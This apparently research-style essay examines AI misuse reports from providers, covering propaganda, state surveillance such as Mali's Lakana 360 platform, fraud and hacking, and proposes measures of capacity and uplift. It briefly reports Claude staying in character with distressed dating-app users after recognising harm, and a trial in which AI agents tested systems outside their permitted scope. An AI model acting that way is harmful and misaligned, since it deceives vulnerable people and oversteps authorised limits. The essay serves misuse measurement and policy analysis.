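AI makes posts much easier to write but helps less with getting people to read them. The posts that Rybar generated in one batch drew audiences of very different sizes, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular than others. Distribution also mattered in fraud, where the Cambodian romance scammers found targets through paid advertisements aimed at young Indonesian men.

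Another case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how a small operation can extend its reach by getting other outlets to publish its work. A user generated articles that praised Russia and criticized Ukraine and the West, and published them under the name of a scholar, Manuel Godsin, whom OpenAI could not trace. One of the user's Facebook pages had only about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. But several African news sites published Godsin's articles, so OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale. By contrast, the Chinese police, with hundreds of operators, got nothing about Takaichi into the mainstream media, as far as OpenAI could tell.

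It also matters whether the audience trusts the source. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which people watched roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. This shifted their partisan preferences more than most well-studied campaign methods do, even in a group for which only a fifth of the videos were political. By contrast, earlier research found that about 140 political advertisements on Facebook or Instagram had a negligible effect.

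Governments have noticed that their own outlets lack this kind of appeal. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok and American views of China, says that few people choose to watch state media and describes influencers as a way around this. The researchers expected Chinese state media to improve viewers' attitudes toward China, but found that it made viewers feel less warmly toward the country.

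Organizational capacity still matters despite these findings. A group has to keep a fake persona interesting for months before people trust it, and AI could help a patient group do this with many personas at once. An analyst should therefore worry more about a group that is slowly gaining real followers than about one that publishes ten times as many posts.

### What the Internet Research Agency achieved

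The best test of whether a large propaganda organization can change an election predates the current generation of AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a steady budget, specialized departments and hundreds of employees, and researchers later measured what happened to people who saw its posts.

The spending is unusually well documented because the FBI obtained the accounts. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement against the chief accountant, describes Project Lakhta, a wider effort that included the agency. The project spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Its budgets covered Facebook advertising, payments to activists, office rent and garbage disposal. The project also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and people in the European Union, so only part of the money was spent targeting the United States.

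The agency's American team had more than 80 employees in July 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. Two employees allegedly visited the United States in 2014 to gather intelligence. The agency paid Americans to take part in political activities without telling them who was paying them.

To find out how this affected voters, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 Americans in April and October 2016, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. Participants also shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect posts from every account the participants followed and identify those from Russian accounts.

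Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans might have had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds, but 1% of the study's participants accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the election campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of posts from the agency was zero. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the agency was mostly reaching people who already supported Donald Trump.

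Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure changed their minds more. They found no meaningful link between exposure and views on eight policy issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or votes. Their central estimate was that exposure reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

That interval does not quite rule out a decisive effect, since Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.78 points each. But nothing in the data suggests one, and the Justice Department did not allege that the agency's conduct had changed the result. The researchers acknowledge limits to the study. They could see which posts were in someone's feed but not which ones the person read, and the posts were not randomly assigned. The study also did not cover Facebook, images and videos, or the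 hacking of political opponents.

The agency did cause some events offline. After the election, it allegedly organized one rally for Trump and another against him in New York on the same day, which comes close to Nimmo's example of a Category Six operation. Eady and colleagues add that the agency's greatest effect may have been convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which weakened their trust in elections. If so, exaggerating a propaganda office's capacity can help it achieve its aims, a risk that people who write misuse reports should consider.

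Project Lakhta's planned monthly budget still rose, from about $1 million for February 2017 to over $1.9 million for June 2018. Its sponsor may have valued the publicity, cared more about other countries, or not known how well the American campaign was working. A growing budget is therefore poor evidence that a program persuades anyone, though it strongly suggests that the program will continue.

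### Why AI may serve autocrats badly

A police state can reach its own citizens more easily than Russian trolls could reach American voters. But it still has to know whom to act against, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI is worse at this than many people think.

Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a cutoff. Lowering it catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, whose anger may create new opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and they argue that because serious dissidents are rare, better technology will not remove it.

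They give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

real threats flagged ÷ (real threats flagged + innocent people flagged)

The system will probably flag all ten threats, but it will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can investigate all 10,000, which is expensive and makes enemies, or ignore most of the alerts.

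The data are also unreliable. People who know which words attract attention stop using them, so past patterns become a poor guide to current behavior. Local officials have reasons to hide unrest or exaggerate their vigilance, because the central government judges them on stability. A model can then turn bad reports into scores that look precise. The police user who had ChatGPT polish status reports may have been contributing to the same problem.

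China's Covid health codes showed how a system like this can backfire. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of uninfected bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. People learned from this that the codes were a political tool. Nationwide protests against the Covid controls followed that November, and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks.

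Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If accuracy rose from 99% to 99.9%, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from about 10,000 to about 1,000, and a large police force could investigate that many. The dilemma would remain, but it would be much less severe.

A bigger problem with using their argument to play down the danger is that they mostly ask whether AI makes autocrats more secure. Anyone an AI system wrongly flags may lose a job, a passport or their freedom, so an inaccurate system can do more harm than an accurate one even if it disappoints the government that owns it.

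They also concede that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect. In many of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the operators were compiling files on people they could already name, such as cardinals and exiled activists. The dilemma is a reason to doubt that AI can find unknown dissidents in a whole population, but it gives little reason to think that known dissidents are safer.

### The Malian platform

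A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records and text messages and can capture voice calls.

An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and have a language model write a dossier on the person who uses it. The system also has features for recognizing someone's voice after they change SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption, guessing when people are meeting in secret, and matching individuals against the national biometric registry. The guesses about secret meetings will presumably include many false alarms, but the dossiers don't depend on those guesses, since the officer may already have a name and number.

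Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the platform writes dossiers without requiring one and keeps data indefinitely. These choices were probably easy to program compared with the rest of the platform, so counting staff or lines of code would miss them, but they may affect how much harm the platform causes more than anything else in its design.

The platform avoids most of the obstacles that limit propaganda. It can work without an audience and without persuading the people it monitors. The state can access the mobile networks and has police who can act on what it learns. According to the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, Mali's security services have already detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and civil society members.

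AI's contribution is also clearer than in the Chinese case, because one consultant did work that would normally take a team of engineers. Mali might still have gotten a similar system without Claude. Companies sell surveillance tools to governments, and a brochure for one of S2T's products turned up in leaked files from Colombia's military. But a consultant with a subscription is probably cheaper than a foreign supplier, and can tailor the system to what the agency wants.

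How well the platform works is less certain. Anthropic writes that it "monitors" the 25 million SIM cards, while *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article in Al-Monitor, describes it as "capable of monitoring" them. The second wording is safer, because Anthropic saw the software being designed but has published no figures on dossiers, arrests or active users, and recognizing one voice among millions is difficult. The analysts behind the missile gap made a similar mistake when they treated the number of missiles the Soviet Union could produce as the number it had.

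Anthropic's ban on the consultant didn't stop the government from deploying the platform, because it runs on local models, as Axios reported. The agency may now find the software harder to repair or extend, unless the consultant has switched to another coding model. The ban has probably made little difference so far to anyone whose phone the platform covers.

### Harm without an incident

Most systems for recording harm are designed around events, such as a crash, a theft or a death. Lakana 360 can do harm every day while working exactly as its owners intended, so there may never be a specific incident to record.

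Suppose the agency uses the platform to find a journalist's source and then detains the source. A newspaper may report the detention, but the agency has no reason to explain how it identified the person, so people outside the government may never connect the detention to the platform.

Surveillance can also work without an arrest. If people believe the state is listening, some will stop calling journalists or going to meetings. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments benefit from exaggerating what their systems can detect, because people then censor themselves. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Even a platform that works badly could lead people to censor themselves, at least until they notice its mistakes.

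The result of added capacity is very hard to document, because the evidence consists of things that didn't happen. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human rights enforcement often relies on visible violations, while AI can help a government deter or disable its opponents before it needs to use visible force. A fall in arrests could mean repression has eased or that it has become more effective.

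Reporting laws don't help much. California's law mainly covers single catastrophes, but a surveillance system harms people one at a time. The EU's law covers only fundamental rights protected by EU law, so it offers little to a phone user in Mali.

Surveillance software can be called harmful without a visible event if there is evidence that it is collecting real people's data and that its owner has a record of abusing people it identifies. Without that requirement, a skeptic could fairly object that any surveillance software counts as harmful. In Mali, the record of abuse is well established, and the evidence of data collection is Anthropic's statement that the agency deployed the platform. Together they justify treating the platform as harmful now, but they give no basis for estimating how many people it has hurt.

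### Where capacity predicts harm

Added capacity predicts harm best in state surveillance, because a government usually has the access and force to act on what it learns. The link is weaker for a commercial vendor without a customer. S2T's pilot, for example, may never have affected anyone.

In hacking, added capacity can turn into harm very quickly. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. An attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to do damage, but victims' defenses can still prevent the harm, and so can a shortage of people to sort through the stolen data or negotiate a ransom.

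Fraud does require persuasion, though only of a small minority. If 1 target in 200 pays, a scam center that can talk to 10,000 people instead of 1,000 gets 50 victims instead of 5, provided the new targets are as gullible as the old ones. The number of victims is therefore limited mainly by the supply of targets. One group that OpenAI banned targeted particularly vulnerable people. It invented at least six law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to scammers. The FBI issued a public warning about the scheme, so there was some outside evidence of harm even though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

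A group's capacity is a poor guide to the harm it will do until it has a weapon that works. The rocket team in Yemen and Aum Shinrikyo's biological program both had trained people and equipment, but their weapons apparently failed. The danger can rise sharply after one successful test, so a long record without casualties is not very reassuring.

Added capacity predicts more content but very little else when propaganda is aimed at the general public. It predicts harm better when the operators have an established outlet or a small, well-chosen audience, or are harassing particular people.

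These judgments rest on a handful of cases, and most misuse reports stop at the ban. Follow-up data would make them much firmer:

| Type of misuse | What to find out after the ban | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Whether the system is in use, how many people it has files on, and what happened to them | Former officials, detainees, lawyers, human rights groups |
| Hacking | How many victims there were, what they lost, and whether the attackers returned with another model | Victims, insurers, incident responders, police |
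| Fraud | How many targets paid, and how much | Banks, payment companies, police |
| Weapons | Whether later tests succeeded and whether anyone used the weapon | Governments, UN panels, investigators who examine recovered parts |
| Propaganda | Who saw the content, and whether their views or behavior changed compared with similar people who didn't see it | Social media platforms, survey researchers |

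The study of the Internet Research Agency is a good model for the last row, because it surveyed the same people before and after an election and had data on what was in their feeds. To repeat it, researchers would need the platforms' cooperation and would have to start before an election.

Providers could also revisit every case after a fixed period, such as a year, and publish what they find. They would have to include the operations that led to no harm. If they revisit only the ones that later made the news, capacity will look like a much better predictor of harm than it is.

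## Can capacity be measured from misuse reports?

Following up on banned operations would show more of the harm they did. Measuring the capacity they gained from AI is a separate problem. It first requires a unit, and the most natural one is a worker.

### Staff-equivalents

RAND's levels for attackers already compare an operation with a team of a certain size. The same idea works for a single task:

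staff-equivalents = (AI's daily output ÷ one unaided worker's daily output) − workers still needed

Suppose a model translates 100 pages a day, and a translator without AI translates 10. If two people have to correct the model's work, the model adds 100 ÷ 10 − 2 = 8 staff-equivalents. An analyst who doesn't subtract those two people credits their work to the model.

A provider can often count the output, because it passes through the provider's own systems. The rate for an unaided worker is usually a guess, so it makes sense to try several estimates.

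### 2.36 million messages

The Chinese company whose dating apps matched users with invented people is a good first test. Anthropic counted roughly 2.36 million messages from Claude in two weeks of April 2026, about 169,000 a day. Anthropic does not report how many messages a human chat worker would have sent, so the rates in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed messages per worker per day | Time per message in an eight-hour day | Workers needed |
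|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4 minutes | about 840 |
| 500 | about 1 minute | about 340 |
| 1,000 | about 30 seconds | about 170 |

These are the workers needed on any one day. The apps ran all week, so if each employee worked five days, the company would need about 470 people at the middle rate.

The middle rate, 500 messages a day per worker, seems demanding but possible. Each invented person sent about 36 messages a day on average, so a worker would be playing about 14 people at once, which is probably manageable for small talk.

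The company still needed to hire real people for video calls. It showed users roughly one gig worker for every three invented people. If that ratio held for all 4,700 invented people, there were nearly 1,600 gig workers. If each spent half an hour a day on the apps, together they would have done the work of about 98 full-time employees. Subtracting those 98 would cut the three estimates to about 745, 240 and 70.

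There is a good argument against subtracting the gig workers, though. A company that paid people to write every message would also have needed people to appear on the video calls. On this view, the gig workers did a separate job that AI neither replaced nor created, and only the people who ran the software should be subtracted from the total. Anthropic does not report how many people ran the software.

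A message count also doesn't measure quality. That omission matters less here than in most cases, because users had a limited quota of messages and paid the company for more. But a model can send an extra message for almost nothing, so a human team might have earned as much with fewer messages. The company's software also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, so some conversations were evidently going badly.

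### Fifteen to thirty articles

The same calculation can make an operation look smaller. The Chinese contractor that did "public opinion monitoring" seems to have been doing the work of an intelligence department. It had an automated system for briefing officials on dissidents, ethnic minorities and foreign media, and some of the briefings recommended actions that only a government could take.

But if a clerk needed half an hour to read, score and summarize an article (again an assumption), the system's 15 to 30 or so articles a day would take 7.5 to 15 hours, or one or two clerks. At 15 minutes an article, one clerk could do it all. At an hour an article, the work would take two to four. If someone spent an hour a day checking the results, that would reduce the labor saved by only an eighth of a worker.

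Anthropic also thought the operation was notable for its place in a bureaucracy, "rather than displaying any novel capabilities". The arithmetic supports that judgment.

The operation may still have been important. A clerk who can read foreign news, knows the government's approved terms and can judge what officials will find sensitive is harder to hire than someone who can flirt by text. And one briefing that sends the police to a dissident's home may do more damage than thousands of messages from a fake girlfriend. Staff-equivalents don't reflect either difference, because they measure only how much labor the AI supplied.

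### The two cases side by side

Staffing is one sign of capacity, along with routinization and continuity. The table below scores both cases on these three signs and on harm, from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (extensive evidence). For staffing, 1 means fewer than 10 staff-equivalents, 2 means 10 to 99, and 3 means 100 or more. The other scores are matters of judgment.

| | Dating apps | Monitoring contractor |
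|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2: deceived at least 25,000 users, with unknown losses | 1: catalogued dissidents for officials, with no known arrests |
| Staffing | 3: about 170 to 840 | 1: about one or two |
| Routinization | 3: conversations in fixed stages, and set payments for gig workers' tasks | 3: a manual under version control, templates and automated reports |
| Continuity | 2: employees and more than 20 apps, but figures for only two weeks | 2: regular briefings and probably government clients, but no dates and no known change of staff |

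The dating company ranks first on harm and on staffing, and the cases tie on the other two.

The staffing ranking is hard to overturn. The dating company has about 70 staff-equivalents even if chat workers could send 1,000 messages a day and the gig workers are subtracted, while the contractor has at most about four even if every article took an hour. But the size of the dating company's gain is very uncertain, with estimates from 70 to 840 staff-equivalents. At the low end, its staffing score drops to 2.

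The harm ranking is much easier to overturn, even though harm is supposed to be the more concrete standard. If a single briefing led to someone's detention, the contractor's score should rise to 2 or 3, but a provider could not learn of the detention from its logs.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. The totals are 10 and 7, but a known detention could add two points to the contractor's 7, and evidence that the work continued after a change of staff could add a third, making the totals equal. Adding them also means treating a few hundred chat workers as interchangeable with a well-kept manual.

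### Missing baselines and inflated numbers

The message count in the dating case is unusually good evidence because it comes from the provider's own records. Most other numbers an analyst needs are weaker evidence.

The biggest gap is the lack of a baseline. Staff-equivalents measure how many people it would take to replace the AI, but uplift depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have hired 40 people and run two apps, AI added the equivalent of about 300 workers at the middle rate. If it would have hired all 340 somewhere with low wages, AI saved it money but added almost no capacity. A provider's records can't show which of these the company would have done.

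Operators often have reason to inflate their own figures, so relying on them can be worse than having none. The Malaysian election platform's dashboards recorded engagement in the millions, but the platform also had a setting for how many artificial views a politician should get. Anthropic saw a request for a million of them for the prime minister. The platform may therefore have faked some of the engagement its dashboards recorded.

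It is also hard to tell how many people are behind an account. One person ran the fake-news operation in Bangladesh using 29 Claude accounts. In one of the biology cases, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An analyst who assumed one person per account would overcount the people in the first case and undercount them in the second, each by a factor of more than ten.

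Groups also divide their work among several AI models. The dating company used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for the gig workers, and another model to make pictures. The second model's provider could easily have mistaken this use for an ordinary typing aid. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweet writer only after OpenAI tipped it off about activity on OpenAI's platform, so neither company's records would contain the full output. No provider can count the dossiers that Lakana 360 produces with local models.

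A provider may be unable to see the most important part of a misuse case. In another of the biology cases, a platform serving dozens of researchers used a competitor's model for the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic likely had the fewest records of the most worrying work.

### Cases nobody caught

Misuse reports describe the cases a provider caught and chose to publish. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that if undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones, any analysis of the detected cases will be biased.

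Suppose there are 50 large, noisy operations and 50 small, careful ones, and a provider catches 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. It will have 40 large cases and 10 small ones, and will conclude that four in five operations are large when the true share is half. If it collects twice as many cases with the same methods, it will have 80 large ones and 20 small ones. Its estimate will be just as wrong, but the provider will be more confident in it.

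Reports also lack a denominator, because Anthropic does not publish how many operations it investigated, how many gained little from Claude, or how many it thinks it missed.

Finally, providers have competing interests, because they benefit both when their models seem powerful and when their safeguards seem to work. Anthropic also uses its biology cases to argue for offering the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. But it publishes unflattering facts too. For example, it reported that when users of the dating apps disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude sometimes recognized the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway.

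Outside checks would help. Goldstein and Sastry (Sastry worked at OpenAI) noted in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

### Three kinds of evidence

Goldstein and Sastry organize the evidence on whether people are likely to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose and divide the assessment into three stages.

Plausibility is whether the system can do the task at all. Testers might try to get a chatbot to hold a conversation as an invented person, and one success is enough. Performance is how well the system does the task, at what cost, and whether it works better than the tools people already have. Researchers assess this with experiments and cost estimates. Observed use is whether people use the system this way in the real world, and the evidence comes from providers' monitoring, journalists, open-source investigators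 and incident databases.

Misuse reports belong to the last stage, but most staff-equivalent calculations are missing a second-stage number, the time a person without AI takes to summarize a foreign article in a set format. Researchers could measure this in an afternoon by timing ten clerks on harmless articles, and the result would replace the half hour assumed for the Chinese contractor.

At the observed-use stage, Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording who used the system, for what purpose and how often. They imagine researchers who worry that terrorists will ask a model to design a new chemical weapon, and then discover that the terrorists use it to plan the timing, location and communications of an attack. An analyst who had tested only the model's chemistry would have missed this organizational benefit.

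The framework has two gaps for anyone judging capacity. CSET, which published a summary of the paper, explains that the framework covers the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research. The framework also has no stage for what a group can still do after losing access to the model. Someone could add a fourth question about whether the group can keep doing the task without the model, but misuse reports seldom contain enough information to answer it.

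### A common measure of uplift

The most direct way to get a baseline is to run an experiment in which some people have AI and others don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a standard way to report the result:

uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without AI and someone can with it, the ratio is infinite. Under the proposal, an infinite ratio is a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

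It also calls for a third condition, in which the AI works alone. Researchers can then test whether the combination adds anything by comparing people who have AI with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. Without this condition, they might credit teamwork for a result the model would have produced anyway.

Because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, studies under the proposal would be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry anyone, such as a fivefold uplift. Most earlier studies fell well short of that. The proposal lists nine studies on harmful tasks, of which four did not publish a sample size and only one released its data. The uplift ratios it gives range from 0.94 to 2.5.

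### A trial with 40 security testers

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent trial in cybersecurity. The researchers recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, or looking for weaknesses in a network with its owner's permission. They paired participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Each participant then had eight hours with their own copy of the same practice network. Experts checked the reported weaknesses and scored them by severity.

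In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got the higher score and found more weaknesses. The size of the uplift depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 2.5 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Median number of weaknesses found | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Share who found a weakness on an internal system | 65% | 15% | 4.3 |

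The medians give larger ratios than the averages because a few people without AI did extremely well and raised their group's average. One of them scored 158, the highest score overall, while the highest score with AI was 135. So even with excellent data, estimates of the uplift ratio range from 2.5 to 7. A common formula will not make studies comparable unless researchers also agree on its inputs.

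Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself. It scored 76, higher than the average person using it, so the human partners seem to have added nothing to the score on average. But the agent alone never reached the internal part of the network, while 13 of the 20 people using it did. The agent ran alone just once, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The trial also helps check the last term in the staff-equivalent formula. A tester with AI found 2.7 times as many weaknesses as a tester without it. Subtracting the tester's own full-time work leaves a gain of about 1.7 staff-equivalents. Participants stepped in 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes each. They also had trouble keeping the agent within bounds. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI tested something they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it.

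A gain of 1.7 workers is much smaller than one would expect from Anthropic's cases, in which one operator did what used to take a team. The two findings may still be compatible. The testers had one day, while the hackers in the misuse report had weeks to build systems that ran without them. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, whereas the trial includes people who gained little from the agent.

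### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, the gap between answering questions and doing the work is wide. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This figure comes from a commentary by a researcher who co-authored the laboratory trial with 153 people, published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. AI can also help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on written questions and programming tasks. Ten came from non-scientific fields and 47 from scientific or technical ones. The novices with AI were roughly four times as accurate.

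The laboratory trial found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people judging success did not know who had used AI.

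Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, but with so few successes the difference means little. The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

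The top of the interval is well below the fivefold uplift that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives as an example of a worrying effect. An uplift that large is therefore very unlikely for novices working alone with mid-2025 models, though current models may give them more help.

### Why individuals are a poor guide to organizations

Both trials kept their participants apart. Hong and colleagues even blocked email and messaging apps to find out what a novice could do without help. That design was right for their question, but it removed nearly everything that makes an organization more than a collection of people, such as dividing up the work, checking each other's results and training replacements.

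An organization's uplift can't be found by multiplying an individual's uplift by the number of employees. Suppose ten writers each produce 10 articles a day, and one editor can check 120. AI lets each writer produce 25, an uplift ratio of 2.5. The office now has 250 drafts a day but can publish only 120, up from 100, so its uplift ratio is 1.2. Most of the extra drafts will go unpublished until the office changes how it checks articles.

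A trial can also underestimate how much AI helps. If one employee uses AI to build a tool that saves all ten writers an hour a day, a trial that tested each writer's skill with a chatbot would not measure that saving.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine earlier studies, one of which had teams as participants. In that study, fifteen teams planned a biological attack on paper, and AI made no significant difference to experts' ratings of how viable the plans were. The study tested whether a group could produce one good plan, not whether it could keep working.

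### What an organizational trial would need

A proper trial would randomly assign whole teams to work either with AI or with only ordinary software. The task would have to be harmless but similar to the work in misuse reports. For instance, teams could monitor foreign news about food safety and send a client a briefing every morning. Judges who didn't know which teams had AI would rate the briefings, so that a team couldn't score higher just by producing more bad ones. The researchers would also record everyone's hours, including time spent correcting the model.

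The most informative tests would come after the teams had settled in. Halfway through, the researchers could replace two members of each team and measure how long the newcomers took to restore the earlier standard. If AI had helped a team write good procedures, its newcomers should reach that standard sooner. Later, the researchers could take the AI away for a week or swap it for a weaker model. Any advantage those teams kept over the teams that never had AI would be the lasting gain in capacity.

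This would be expensive, because each team counts as only one observation. Forty teams of six would need 240 people, many more than the biology trial, and would give only 20 results on each side. If everyone worked the same 156 hours as the biology volunteers, at an assumed $25 an hour, wages alone would come to about $940,000, which is a lot for an academic study but not for a large AI company.

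Even a good trial would use law-abiding volunteers, who wouldn't fear arrest and would have less reason than real adversaries to lie to their managers. Goldstein and Sastry point out that nobody can directly test how Russia's Internet Research Agency would use a new AI system without giving it one, which would plainly be unethical.

Bans offer a partial way around this problem. When a provider closes a group's accounts, it takes away a model on a known date, as the researchers would in the trial. If the group posts in public, outsiders can count its output before and after. A large, lasting fall would suggest that the group depended on that model, while a quick recovery would suggest that it had kept its procedures and found a substitute. After Anthropic banned the platform that served biology researchers in May 2026, for example, its operator regained access within days and was developing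 the platform again within weeks. Providers could publish the time between ban and recovery for every group they ban, though a group that goes quiet may just be hiding better.
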